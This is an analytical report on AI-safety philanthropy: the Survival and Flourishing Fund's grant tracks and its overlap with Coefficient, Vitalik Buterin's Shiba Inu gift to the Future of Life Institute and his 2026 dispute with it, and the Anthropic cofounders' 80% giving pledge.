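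Close social ties also produce conflicts of interest. MIRI received $1.607 million in 2025, one of the largest grants, while its chief executive and its president sat on the Main Track. Only $46,000 came from the Main Track, and the other $1.561 million came from the Freedom Track. That split is consistent with SFF enforcing its rule that recommenders can't fund groups with which they have a conflict. Mowshowitz had pointed out after his own round that the rule matters less than it seems, because a grant needs only one enthusiastic recommender and others on the panel can supply the money. The Balsa Policy Institute, which he founded, received $33,000 from the Freedom Track in 2024, when he was one of that track's three recommenders. The same rule would have required the money to come from one of the other two.

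### Mowshowitz's account of the 2021 round

Mowshowitz's account of the process is the most useful because he took part in it while disagreeing with much of effective altruism. He wrote that SFF had no official relationship with the movement and that the person who ran it did not consider himself an effective altruist. SFF's website didn't use the words "effective" or "altruist". But he thought effective altruists had largely captured the round. More than half of the money went to organisations whose application titles had explicit effective altruist branding. He counted Lightcone, which runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, among them.

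By his account, no one ordered this. Most of the other recommenders thought in effective altruist terms, whether or not they called themselves effective altruists, and SFF was asking the same question the movement asks, how to do the most good with a sum of money. The recommenders had limited time and already knew many of the applicants. They relied on reputations within the movement to judge a group's competence, track record and trustworthiness. A group with a familiar kind of plan, such as writing papers on AI policy, could convince them more easily than one with a new kind of plan.

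Mowshowitz also thought there was too much money for the number of good applicants the panel knew of. Any recommender given the whole sum would have returned a substantial part of it. The panel therefore hardly had to compare applicants with one another. A group had to meet a minimum standard and show that it could spend the money, and people with friends on the panel could learn how to do both. He urged more organisations to apply, and he explained the rules in public partly because keeping them obscure would favour insiders.

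Mowshowitz's opinion of effective altruism may have affected what he noticed, and he was careful to praise the other recommenders' honesty and effort. The round also took place before FTX collapsed, when the effective altruist label still attracted money. He said that one other recommender shared many of his concerns and that together they changed some decisions. Tallinn has since brought him back at least twice, which suggests that Tallinn values some disagreement on the panel. But Mowshowitz comes from the rationalist community and counts many effective altruists as friends, so he adds more to the panel's range of opinion than to its range of social ties.

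### Whether the Freedom and Fairness tracks brought in outsiders

In 2024 SFF added two panels of three recommenders each, alongside the six recommenders on the Main Track. The Freedom Track is for work that stops AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track is for work that uses AI to empower people who have little power. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists free speech, privacy, private property and the right of separate territories to regulate technology in their own ways under Freedom. Under Fairness it lists monopolies in AI, unfair discrimination, and a larger role for the world's majority in governing AI and sharing its benefits. AI ethics researchers study many of these subjects, often while criticising the attention that others give to human extinction.

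The Fairness Track brought in outsiders as evaluators. Solaiman, Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár all came to the subject through industry or universities. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár had written a paper together arguing that AI safety should cover more than preventing extinction, so their opinions were probably not fully independent.

The Fairness Track also funded new recipients, at least at first. About half of its $2.26 million in 2024 went to universities. The largest university grants were $365,000 for Emma Pierson's research at the University of California, Berkeley, and $326,000 for an AI governance lab at Brown University. Another $258,000 went to JUSTICE, a British charity that works on legal reform. None of the three received money from either of the other tracks or from the simulated average recommender, so they would probably have received nothing without the Fairness Track. SFF's call for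 applications also reached academics with no connection to effective altruism. The University of Southern California's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*, a notice from its research office, invited faculty members to compete for the university's one application in 2025.

The effect was much weaker in 2025. The track's largest grant, $318,000, went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford. FAR.AI, whose main supporters include Coefficient, and a responsible AI lab at Cornell University each got $170,000. The Centre and FAR.AI, the two insider groups, together received 27 percent of the track's money. Shared grantees alone don't show that the track's recommenders thought like insiders, but its budget had become marginal anyway.

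| Source of the recommendation | 2024 | Share of round | 2025 | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78m | 62% | $14.97m | 44% |
| Freedom Track | $3.29m | 17% | $13.99m | 41% |
| Fairness Track | $2.26m | 12% | $1.80m | 5% |
| Simulated average recommender | $1.69m | 9% | $3.58m | 10% |
| Total | $19.01m | 100% | $34.33m | 100% |

The Freedom Track directed almost $14 million in 2025, though SFF had expected between $2 million and $4 million. Little of the extra money went to newcomers. The track's largest grants after MIRI's were $1 million to PIBBSS, which trains AI safety researchers from other disciplines, and $749,000 to the RAND Corporation's centre on technology and security. In practice, the Freedom Track had become a second Main Track, and SFF acknowledged that recommenders had ignored the boundaries between tracks so much that the totals for each track meant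 less than before.

Tallinn's choices probably explain part of this shift. The algorithm sends more money through the recommenders the funder values more, so a track can exceed its budget by $10 million only if his curves or later adjustments allow it. He seems to have trusted the Freedom recommenders, including Mowshowitz, far more than the Fairness recommenders, or to have found their favourite grants more persuasive. The Fairness recommenders may also have seen fewer applicants they wanted to fund.

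For 2026 SFF kept both tracks and planned three separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement", which includes research on raising human intelligence. It planned to distribute $2 million to $4 million in each of these rounds, out of a total of $20 million to $40 million, and to give each its own recommenders with experience in the subject. SFF said it wanted to fund kinds of organisations it had not funded before. Having climate scientists as recommenders would be a real change for Tallinn, but animal welfare is one of effective altruism's oldest causes, and its panel could easily include people from the movement.

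### How much SFF gives, and how much of it goes to AI

SFF has organised about $152 million of grants since 2019. A copy of its home page in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* lists $2 million for 2019, $20 million for 2021, $41 million for 2024 and $35 million for 2025. The 2025 total is less than a tenth of what Manifund estimates Coefficient gave to AI safety that year.

The published S-process tables do not account for all of this money. In 2024 the main round distributed $19.86 million, and a smaller round distributed $4.1 million for chips with built-in ways to check or limit how people use them to run AI. That leaves about $17 million of the year's $41 million. Much of it probably came from the Initiative Committee, which SFF set up that year to make grants without taking applications. The committee consists of Tallinn, SFF's advisers and between two and five anonymous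 voters, so SFF's recommenders may not have made some of its largest decisions that year.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, estimated that about 86 percent of the 2025 round went to AI. The estimate is based on the websites of the 89 recommended organisations, each of which was assigned to one or two causes. Groups that worked only or mainly on AI received $28.2 million. Including the full grants of every group that did some AI work raised the total to $30.6 million, and the post used the midpoint, $29.4 million. Biosecurity got about $2.6 million, and most of the rest went to subjects such as fertility, longevity and mathematics. A rougher count for 2024 put AI at about four-fifths. The post suggests that SFF used to spread its money more widely, with more for nuclear risk and for disasters of any kind.

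In 2025 SFF introduced matching pledges, under which Tallinn pays a group only if it raises money elsewhere. These made up $9.7 million of the round, or 28 percent. Applicants that accepted one got a boost in the algorithm and chose their own matching rate. FAR.AI, for example, chose to receive 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.9 million to collect its full $719,000. SFF says it wants grantees to have more donors and be more independent. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists more grants for other donors to consider, though donors who follow it are relying on the judgment of Tallinn's panel.

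### How many grantees SFF shares with Coefficient

Measuring the full overlap in grantees would require checking every recipient in SFF's 2025 round against Coefficient's grants database. Checking only Coefficient's best-known grants is easier and gives a minimum. Here a recipient counts as shared if Coefficient has ever publicly funded it, including under its former name, Open Philanthropy. For each shared recipient, the calculation includes the full amount SFF recommended, with matching pledges, but excludes separate projects for which the recipient only handles the money.

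At least twelve of the 89 organisations qualify: FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Lightcone, MIRI, the training programme MATS, Metaculus, RAND, the research group Rethink Priorities, SecureBio and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. They make up 13 percent of the round's recipients, and SFF recommended $8.8 million for them, or 26 percent of the round's money. The overlap is higher than this count shows, because it excludes Coefficient's many smaller grants.

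The figure would be lower if it covered only current support. Open Philanthropy's last large grant to MIRI dates from 2020, and Good Ventures later stopped supporting Lightcone. Without those two, the minimum falls to $5.9 million, or 17 percent. MIRI and Lightcone were among the five largest recipients in SFF's 2025 round, with $1.6 million and $1.3 million. These grants are the best evidence that SFF funds some organisations after Coefficient has lost interest in them. Both groups are nonetheless central to the rationalist community, and Tallinn had known MIRI's founder for 16 years.

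In 2025, the simulated average recommender's three largest grants went to FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Tarbell, and made up 42 percent of the money it directed. Coefficient supports all three organizations. This suggests that SFF's choices somewhat resemble Coefficient's when it averages its recommenders' opinions, and differ more when a few people feel strongly, as with the $1.561 million that the Freedom Track gave to MIRI. The evidence is only three grants in one round, and the averages also depend on what the other recommenders had already funded. But the pattern fits the purpose of SFF's process, which lets a few enthusiastic recommenders fund a group even when most are lukewarm about it.

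Some of SFF's other grants have little to do with Coefficient's work on AI and biosecurity. Recipients include Ovelle Bio, which is trying to grow human eggs from stem cells, and the Vitalism Charity Project, which campaigns against ageing. SFF also recommended $518,000 in 2024 and $777,000 in 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank in Washington. A second funder is especially useful to such groups because Good Ventures may turn them down, whether or not this think tank ever asked Coefficient for money.

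Tallinn's personal connections matter too. The Center for AI Safety, where he has a board seat, and its lobbying arm were together the largest recipients in 2024. SFF recommended $2.8 million for them, or 15 percent of the round, nearly all of it from the Main Track. The centre, which Coefficient has also funded, may well have deserved the money, but the recommenders knew who had invited them and whose money they were spending.

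SFF gives very little directly to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central organisation. In 2025 it recommended $117,000 for the centre, all from the Main Track. In 2024 it recommended $530,000 for the centre's American arm, but that money was for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a separate grantmaker that the arm hosted, and not for the centre's own work. Together, these were 1.2 percent of what SFF recommended in those rounds.

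Judging by its recipients' names, SFF has moved far from effective altruism since Mowshowitz's first round. He found that most of the money in 2021 went to groups with effective altruist branding, including Lightcone. In 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism and Lightcone together received 4 percent, and hardly any other recipient had a name that recalled the movement. Some of that change is real, because the 2025 round was larger and funded university labs, policy groups and start-ups that few effective altruists had started, but some of it is probably only because groups avoided the label after FTX's collapse.

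## Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cryptocurrency worth about $665.8 million on paper, with no conditions attached. This single gift left him without the control that Tallinn, an FLI co-founder, keeps by deciding each year how much to give and how far to trust his advisers. Buterin considered himself an effective altruist at the time. Five years later, he publicly objected to what FLI was doing with the money.

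### A marketing stunt that became a donation

Shiba Inu is a dog-themed cryptocurrency whose developers hoped it would become the next Dogecoin. They sent half of all the tokens to Buterin's public Ethereum address without asking him. According to ForkLog, their white paper called this a partial "burn". Burning a token means sending it to an address that nobody can use, which makes the remaining tokens scarcer. Buterin could use his address, but the developers assumed he wouldn't bother, and meanwhile they could advertise that he owned half the supply. The makers of at least two other dog-themed coins did the same, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens* (2021).

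By May 2021 Buterin's 505 trillion Shiba Inu tokens had a paper value of more than $13 billion, and he wanted to sell before the price collapsed. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Malwa, 2026) retells his account of how he accessed them. He called his stepmother in Canada, who went into his closet and read out a 78-digit number, and he added it to another 78-digit number on a piece of paper in his backpack.

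On 12 May he began selling the dog-themed coins for ether. He raised 15,719 ether, then worth about $63 million, according to Fight Aging!'s *Vitalik Buterin Donates More than $2 Million to the Methuselah Foundation* (2021). He gave away slightly more than that, along with some of the coins.

| Recipient in 2021 | Work | Gift | Value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | Finds cost-effective charities, mostly in global health | 13,292 ether | About $54m |
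| MIRI | AI safety | 1,050 ether | $4.4m |
| Methuselah Foundation | Research against ageing | 1,000 ether and 430 billion Dogelon Mars tokens | About $4m, plus the tokens |
| Charter Cities Institute | New cities with their own rules | 500 ether | About $2m |
| CryptoRelief | Covid relief in India | 500 ether and 50 trillion Shiba Inu tokens | $1.8m, plus over $1bn on paper |
| FLI | Extreme risks, above all from AI | Shiba Inu tokens | $665.8m on paper |

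The price of Shiba Inu fell sharply, and some holders attacked Buterin online. Fortune (2021) reported that Sandeep Nailwal, who ran CryptoRelief, promised them that CryptoRelief would sell responsibly. Within days Buterin destroyed about 90 percent of his remaining Shiba Inu tokens. That is why the two large gifts, to CryptoRelief and FLI, came to so much less than $13 billion.

### How much FLI received

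A holding's paper value is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, but its owner may be unable to sell it for anything close to that amount. Buterin sold his coins through Uniswap, an exchange that keeps pools of two currencies and sets prices by formula. If a pool contains *x* Shiba Inu tokens and *y* ether, someone who sells it *s* tokens gets *y* × *s*/(*x* + *s*) ether, before fees. For example, if the pool contains $20 million worth of each currency and a charity sells tokens with a paper value of $660 million, 33 times as many as the pool holds, the charity gets 33/34 of the pool's ether. That is about $19.4 million, and selling more tokens could never bring the total above $20 million.

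The size of that pool is hypothetical, but Buterin has written that he expected FLI to raise only $10 million to $25 million from its tokens because so few people were buying them. Instead it raised roughly $500 million. CryptoRelief had similar success with its share.

FLI's 2021 tax return fits his figure fairly well. FLI reported $670.5 million in contributions, nearly all from Buterin, and a $123.6 million loss on assets it sold, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of FLI's filings. Subtracting that loss from Buterin's $665.8 million gift leaves $542 million. But FLI lost another $150.8 million on investments in 2022, as its *Statements of Financial Position* show. It did not break that loss down, so the loss could have come from unsold tokens or from whatever FLI had bought with the proceeds of its sales. After both losses, about $391 million of the gift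 remained for FLI to spend or pass on.

Buterin expected his gift to FLI to be worth $10 million to $25 million. That range is a better guide to his ties than the headline figure, which exaggerates how much he meant to entrust to FLI. Even $10 million would have transformed FLI, which spent $469,000 in 2020, paid its officers nothing that year, and had raised about $13.5 million in total in the seven years before the gift.

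### Whether effective altruists influenced the gifts

*How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion in Crypto*, a post on the movement's online forum, names three people who tried to influence Buterin in May 2021. Greg Colbourn noticed how large Buterin's holdings were and suggested in a Facebook group that somebody ask him to cash out about $1 billion for effective altruist causes. Luke Cockerham advised against asking on Twitter, because traders would see that a huge sale might be coming, and noted that Buterin's father was active on Facebook. Diego Caleiro then approached the father, who was non-committal, but Caleiro believed the message would reach Buterin anyway.

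In *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M (in ETH) to GiveWell*, a forum thread from the same month, one participant wrote that several people from rationalist and effective altruist investing groups had also contacted Buterin, directly and through people closer to him. Buterin made his gifts less than two days after the Facebook discussions began.

The timing suggests that the messages may have influenced Buterin, but nobody involved has cited a reply from him or any remark of his about them. Neither Colbourn nor the participant in the thread was sure that the group could claim credit. Buterin also had an obvious reason to sell that week, since he thought he was holding a bubble. CryptoRelief, which received most of what he gave away that week, had been asking cryptocurrency owners for money since 24 April.

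Buterin's years of reading are better evidence of influence. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he had absorbed effective altruism from GiveWell, LessWrong and *Slate Star Codex*, Scott Alexander's earlier blog. Most of the ether he gave away in May 2021 went to GiveWell, and another 1,050 ether went to MIRI, whose founder also started LessWrong. MIRI called the gift a surprise. Buterin had already discussed effective altruism on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2019, so he would probably have thought of GiveWell without a stranger writing to his father.

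The story of the Facebook messages also has little to do with FLI, since it covers the gifts of 12 and 13 May and none of the three people is known to have recommended FLI. According to Buterin, FLI presented him with a plan to reduce the risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, with some work on peace and on helping people reason better. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* (2026) reports that the plan's breadth convinced him. The people who ran FLI are therefore the members of the effective altruist network with the clearest part in the gift to FLI.

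### Buterin's own account of effective altruism

Buterin told 80,000 Hours after FTX's collapse that he "fully identified as EA" when he got the Shiba Inu tokens. Tallinn is not known to have made as strong a statement about himself. Buterin said he still believed in the milder version of the movement he had learned online, which compared charities, bought malaria nets and warned people against trusting their own certainty too much. He distinguished it from the version he associated with Berkeley, which met in person and concentrated on AI.

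As proof, he pointed out that the largest share of his 2021 gifts had gone to global public health. This is true, but only by a small margin. CryptoRelief and FLI each raised about $500 million, so nearly half of the money that charities eventually got from his tokens went to an organisation known mainly for its work on AI. His description fits the gifts he intended much better. If FLI had raised the $10 million to $25 million he expected, GiveWell alone would have received at least twice as much as FLI.

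His giving since then has been just as mixed. In April 2022 he sent 1,500 ether, worth about $5 million, to Ukraine, half to a government fund and half to a humanitarian charity (Locke, 2022, *Russian-born Ethereum cofounder Vitalik Buterin quietly donates $5 million to Ukraine relief*). Part of the CryptoRelief money went to Balvi, his pandemic research initiative. Index.vn's *Vitalik Buterin donates 64 ETH to the Animal Welfare Fund* reports a gift of about $147,000 to one of the effective altruist movement's pooled funds. He told 80,000 Hours that he treats charity much like his diet, doing a little of everything that seems sensible.

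Buterin agrees with effective altruists on some basic points. He thinks that a problem affecting a billion people is a thousand times as important as one affecting a million, and in 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophe from AI, such as human extinction, at 8 or 9 percent. But he was equally worried that efforts to prevent a catastrophe would concentrate too much power. If people give a single organisation control of AI to prevent disaster, he said, they may create a government that nobody can escape. He favours "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as computer security and defences against pandemics, without giving anyone control over everyone else.

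In that interview, he also warned against people in AI safety who think being right entitles them to break rules they would want their opponents to follow. He recalled effective altruists arguing ten years earlier for staying out of politics, because people on opposite sides mostly cancel each other out. He contrasted this with Bankman-Fried's enormous political donations.

Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) lists Buterin with Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Open Philanthropy among the donors who brought fears about AI into the mainstream. The list is fair about where the money went, but it makes the donors look more alike than they were. Bankman-Fried and Open Philanthropy had staff in the effective altruism movement who chose grants. Buterin's known ties to the movement come mostly from his reading, and he appears to have picked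 his recipients himself.

### Where FLI's money went

FLI held Buterin's gift only briefly. In 2022 it gave $372.7 million to other organisations, and by the end of 2023 it had $1.2 million left in its own accounts.

| Year | Contributions to FLI | Of which from the Lightcone Foundation | FLI's spending, including grants | FLI's net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5m | – | $0.5m | $2.4m |
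| 2021 | $670.5m | – | $16.1m | $537.1m |
| 2022 | $0.02m | – | $379.0m | $11.6m |
| 2023 | $4.9m | $4.25m | $16.3m | $1.2m |
| 2024 | $21.1m | $21.05m | $17.4m | $5.1m |
| 2025 | $45.2m | $45.2m | $46.2m | $4.3m |

The largest known transfer, $162.6 million, set up the Lightcone Foundation, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in a fundraising database. The foundation is separate from the Lightcone that runs LessWrong. Max Tegmark, listed as FLI's president in its 2024 tax return, leads the foundation, and FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, sits on its board. Another $25 million set up the Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organisations and has Aguirre as its president. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but Siviq and Cause IQ, which also collect charities' tax returns, list the money as arriving in 2022.

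The Lightcone Foundation has since sent a lot of the money back. According to *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* on InfluenceWatch, a conservative website, FLI reported income of $624,714 for 2023, but its tax return shows contributions of $4,874,714. The $4.25 million difference exactly matches a grant to FLI listed in Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation*. Similarly, an earlier version of FLI's *Finances* page listed just $85,000 from individual and new donors for 2024, and a $21.05 million grant from the foundation accounts for almost all the rest of its income that year. In 2025 the foundation provided $45.2 million, or 99 percent of FLI's revenue, according to FLI's *Financial Statements*.

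FLI describes this money as an endowment, which charities often and legitimately keep in a separate legal body. But someone who looked only at FLI's tax returns might think that Buterin's money ran out in 2022 and that a major new donor arrived the next year.

The two founding grants account for $187.6 million of the $372.7 million that FLI gave away in 2022. Kindora's list does not identify recipients for most of the other $185 million. Charities can also give through donor-advised funds, and their tax returns then name only the fund's sponsor. FLI and the Lightcone Foundation have together given at least $33.2 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of such funds. For one payment of $2.5 million, FLI named the projects it was supporting, including the youth group Encode and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. For two payments of $10 million each, the returns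 gave only charitable work in support of the donor's mission as the purpose.

FLI's recent spending is easier to follow. It gave $9.9 million in grants in 2023 and $26.7 million in 2025. In 2025 it also spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, $5 million on staff and $4.4 million on legal and other professional fees. Its best-known grants are probably the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships, which fund doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to work on preventing AI from causing human extinction. FLI expanded the programme in 2023, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2025). It has also invited proposals on how to stop AI from concentrating power, how international institutions might govern AI, and what a nuclear war would do to people far from the explosions.

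### FLI's place in the effective altruist network

Few of FLI's five founders came from effective altruist organisations. Tegmark and Aguirre are physicists, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, Tegmark's wife, is a psychologist. Viktoriya Krakovna works on AI safety at Google DeepMind. The fifth founder was Tallinn. All five were still on the board, according to FLI's 2024 tax return.

Elon Musk paid for FLI's first programme of academic grants on AI safety soon after the institute opened in 2014. Open Philanthropy gave it $1.9 million, about a seventh of what FLI raised before Buterin's gift if the full amount had arrived by then. SFF gave about $500,000, and Founders Pledge, an effective altruist group that advises entrepreneurs on giving, also contributed. Before 2021, FLI therefore depended partly on the effective altruist network, but never mainly on Coefficient.

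FLI still treats effective altruists as people it owes explanations. In January 2023, people criticised FLI for considering a grant to the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, which is connected to a Swedish news site. FLI had liked the proposal at first but then rejected it. Tegmark posted the official statement on the EA Forum. The forum also has a page, *Vitalik Buterin*, that collects posts about him, and its first entry about the Buterin fellowships is an announcement from the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan. These posts are signs of social contact between FLI and effective altruists, but they don't show who makes FLI's decisions.

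The institute's grant recipients are more distinctive. Kindora lists about $16.3 million of grants besides those to the two foundations the institute set up and an unexplained $10 million payment to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. About half, $8.3 million, went to the Improve the News Foundation, a project of Tegmark's that compares how outlets cover the same story. Other recipients included a biodiversity conservation project and the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, neither typical of Coefficient's AI programme.

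Some of the money did go to organisations at the centre of the effective altruist network. FLI gave $365,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for work with the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, $100,000 to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors in the movement, and $161,865 to Good Ventures for a machine learning fellowship programme. Together these grants make up about 4 percent of the $16.3 million. The full overlap with Coefficient is higher, since both also funded Tarbell, but it could hardly exceed half, because Coefficient does not appear to have funded Improve the News. FLI may have changed its giving in 2025, when it gave away more than all the grants counted here combined.

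FLI relies less than SFF on organisations that Coefficient knows well, but it gives a lot to organisations its own leaders run. FLI's accounts also list the Beneficial AI Foundation, which received $1.9 million from the Lightcone Foundation, as a related organisation. Critics of Coefficient's judgement might welcome this pattern of giving, but a research group with no connection to either Coefficient or FLI's board would have less reason to.

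FLI's public campaigns differ more from the rest of the network's work than its grants do. In October 2025 it went beyond its 2023 pause letter and organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task) until scientists broadly agree it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. FLI also grades AI companies on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index, and says in its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) that it helped shape the European Union's AI Act. According to its newsletter, in 2026 it set up a centre for lawsuits over AI and filed a brief in the New York Times's case against OpenAI.

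The institute has also looked for allies who have little in common with effective altruists. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. All four had endorsed a declaration calling for human control of AI and accountability for AI companies. This kind of Washington coalition is almost the opposite of the movement Buterin remembered, whose members thought politics was a waste of effort.

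FLI takes no money from companies trying to build human-level AI, and its current *Finances* page lists Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among those it refuses. But Tallinn, one of its five directors, owns a large stake in Anthropic. FLI says he takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest rules as the other directors, though it used to name him as the exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions. Refusing corporate gifts prevents one kind of pressure, but the conflict-of-interest rules matter more when a director's fortune depends on a company that FLI grades.

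### The disagreement of 2026

In a post on X on 13 March 2026, Buterin explained how far he and FLI had diverged. He wrote that FLI had shifted from the broad programme he supported in 2021 to mainly cultural and political campaigning. By his account, FLI justified the shift by arguing that human-level AI was approaching quickly and that somebody had to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before making them public.

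His first example was FLI's approach to biological weapons. FLI wants developers to build restrictions into AI models and machines that synthesise biological material, so that both refuse dangerous requests. Buterin called this "very fragile". Users can find prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and anyone with a copy of the model can remove the restrictions by training it further. He argued that people who notice this will want to ban openly available models, and then to help one trusted company dominate the world and stop everyone else from catching up.

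He is right that such restrictions can fail, although one that an expert can evade may still stop an amateur. The later steps of his argument are weaker as a criticism of FLI. FLI refuses Anthropic's money and wants superintelligence prohibited for everyone, so it is not asking for one trusted company to win. But somebody would need the power to enforce a worldwide prohibition, so his older fear about concentrated authority still applies.

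Buterin's other main objection was that governments that restrict a dangerous technology usually exempt their own security agencies, which may be among its most dangerous users. He cited leaks from government laboratories. The AI Act is a good example of such an exemption, since it does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. FLI could reply that a law with this gap is better than no law, and that unregulated companies would sell to the same agencies anyway.

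Buterin and FLI disagree mostly about methods and about whom to trust with power, and neither takes an absolute position. In 2024 Buterin said he was open to the possibility that people would have to slow down some kinds of technology. In his 2026 post he praised FLI's research on preventing AI from concentrating power and said he was "heartened" by its declaration uniting conservatives, progressives and libertarians.

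Malwa writes that FLI is spending hundreds of millions of dollars in ways that make Buterin uncomfortable. FLI's accounts suggest a smaller figure. It spent about $80 million from 2023 to 2025, including grants to other organisations, although its sister organisations spent additional money. FLI did not immediately answer Malwa's questions. Its *Finances* page, updated since the dispute, describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

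Buterin's ties to effective altruism are therefore a poor guide to what FLI does today. He identified with the movement when he gave, and his later complaints draw on lessons he had learned from it about staying out of politics and distrusting one's own certainty. But his gift freed FLI from having to please either him or Coefficient, so it could campaign for a ban on superintelligence without seeking any large donor's approval. This independence also leaves one of the field's biggest pools of money under the control of the small group, including Tallinn, that has run FLI since 2014.

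That freedom may not last. Kindora puts the Lightcone Foundation's assets at $174.4 million, which would last less than four years without investment gains if the foundation kept paying FLI what it paid in 2025. Unless some of the unidentified $185 million is also available, FLI would then need new donors, who could attach conditions that Buterin did not.

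## The Anthropic cofounders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth

Anthropic's seven cofounders have promised to give away shares that were worth about $112 billion when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, roughly 14 times what Coefficient has directed to all its causes since 2014. Buterin gave FLI his tokens in a single irrevocable gift, whereas the cofounders, as far as outsiders can tell, have given away only a very small part of their shares, and they can change their minds about the rest. Two of them have closer personal ties to effective altruism than either Buterin or Tallinn, although both cofounders now publicly distance themselves from it.

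### What the seven promised

The seven cofounders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Chris Olah. They all left OpenAI to start Anthropic in January 2021. Anthropic says they made the pledge at the company's founding. The public learned of it in December 2024, when Anthropic released a video conversation in which the cofounders mentioned it in passing. Dario Amodei stated it plainly in an essay in January 2026.

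In the essay, Amodei wrote that the cofounders would give away 80 percent of their wealth. The wording was slightly different in the share prospectus of October 2026, where Anthropic wrote that each of them had pledged to "dedicate 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes", as Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. For people whose wealth is almost entirely in Anthropic shares, the two promises are nearly equivalent today, but they could later require different amounts. If a cofounder sold $1 billion of shares and invested the money in something that doubled in value, the promise about wealth would require a gift of $1.6 billion, while the promise about equity might require only $800 million.

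Neither version of the pledge is legally binding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The cofounders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. They may use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or something else.

Tallinn's 2020 pledge was much easier to check because it had a published formula and an end date. The cofounders' pledge has no dates, so one of them could give nothing by 2040 without breaking it. The main pressures on them to keep it are their reputations and the awkwardness of being the only one of the seven to back out.

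Other rich people's pledges give some reason to doubt that the cofounders will follow through. Fore (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* that critics of the Giving Pledge, under which billionaires promise most of their wealth to charity, complain that most signers have yet to do so. David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little in the early years because they are busy. He still expected Anthropic's donors to follow through eventually, since he could not see what else they would do with so much money.

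A lock-up also prevents the cofounders from selling most of their shares for up to 365 days after 18 November 2026, though it could end sooner, once Anthropic has reported its results for the third quarter of 2027. Some of the shares could become available for sale after about 180 days. The cofounders will probably not make many very large gifts to charities before the second half of 2027.

The cofounders could give away everything they have pledged, and more, without losing any control of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company, owned jointly by the seven cofounders, that holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua found that each cofounder keeps a say in how that company votes as long as they hold at least 2 percent of the ordinary voting shares they had at the listing. This makes the pledge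 more believable, because founders often keep shares for the votes attached to them. It also means that the cofounders would go on running Anthropic while funding charities, some of which might want to criticise it.

### How $37.8 billion became $112 billion

Estimates of the pledge's value rose more than fivefold during 2026. Seven cofounders each pledged 80 percent of their wealth, so a pledge worth *P* at a company valuation of *V* implies an average stake of *P*/(0.8 × 7 × *V*). For example, a $37.8 billion pledge at a $380 billion valuation implies an average stake of 1.8 percent.

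| Date in 2026 | Basis of the estimate | Value of Anthropic | Value of the pledge | Average stake implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Forbes's figure of $3.7bn for each cofounder | $183bn | $20.7bn | 2.0% |
| February | Forbes's estimate of each stake, at that month's funding round | $380bn | $37.8bn | 1.8% |
| October | Share counts in the prospectus, at the last private price of $58.90 | About $1,000bn | $79.4bn | 1.4% |
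| November | The same share counts, at the listing price of $83 | About $1,500bn | $112bn | 1.3% |

Between February and November, Anthropic's value roughly quadrupled, while the value of the pledge only tripled. Part of the difference arose because Forbes had to guess the cofounders' stakes, whereas the prospectus gave the number of shares. The cofounders hold 1.69 billion between them, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated was about a tenth of the company. The rest is due to dilution, since issuing new shares to investors and staff reduces the founders' fraction of the company even if they sell nothing. Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares at the end of June, including those promised but not yet issued, and the valuation at the listing implies about 18.1 billion.

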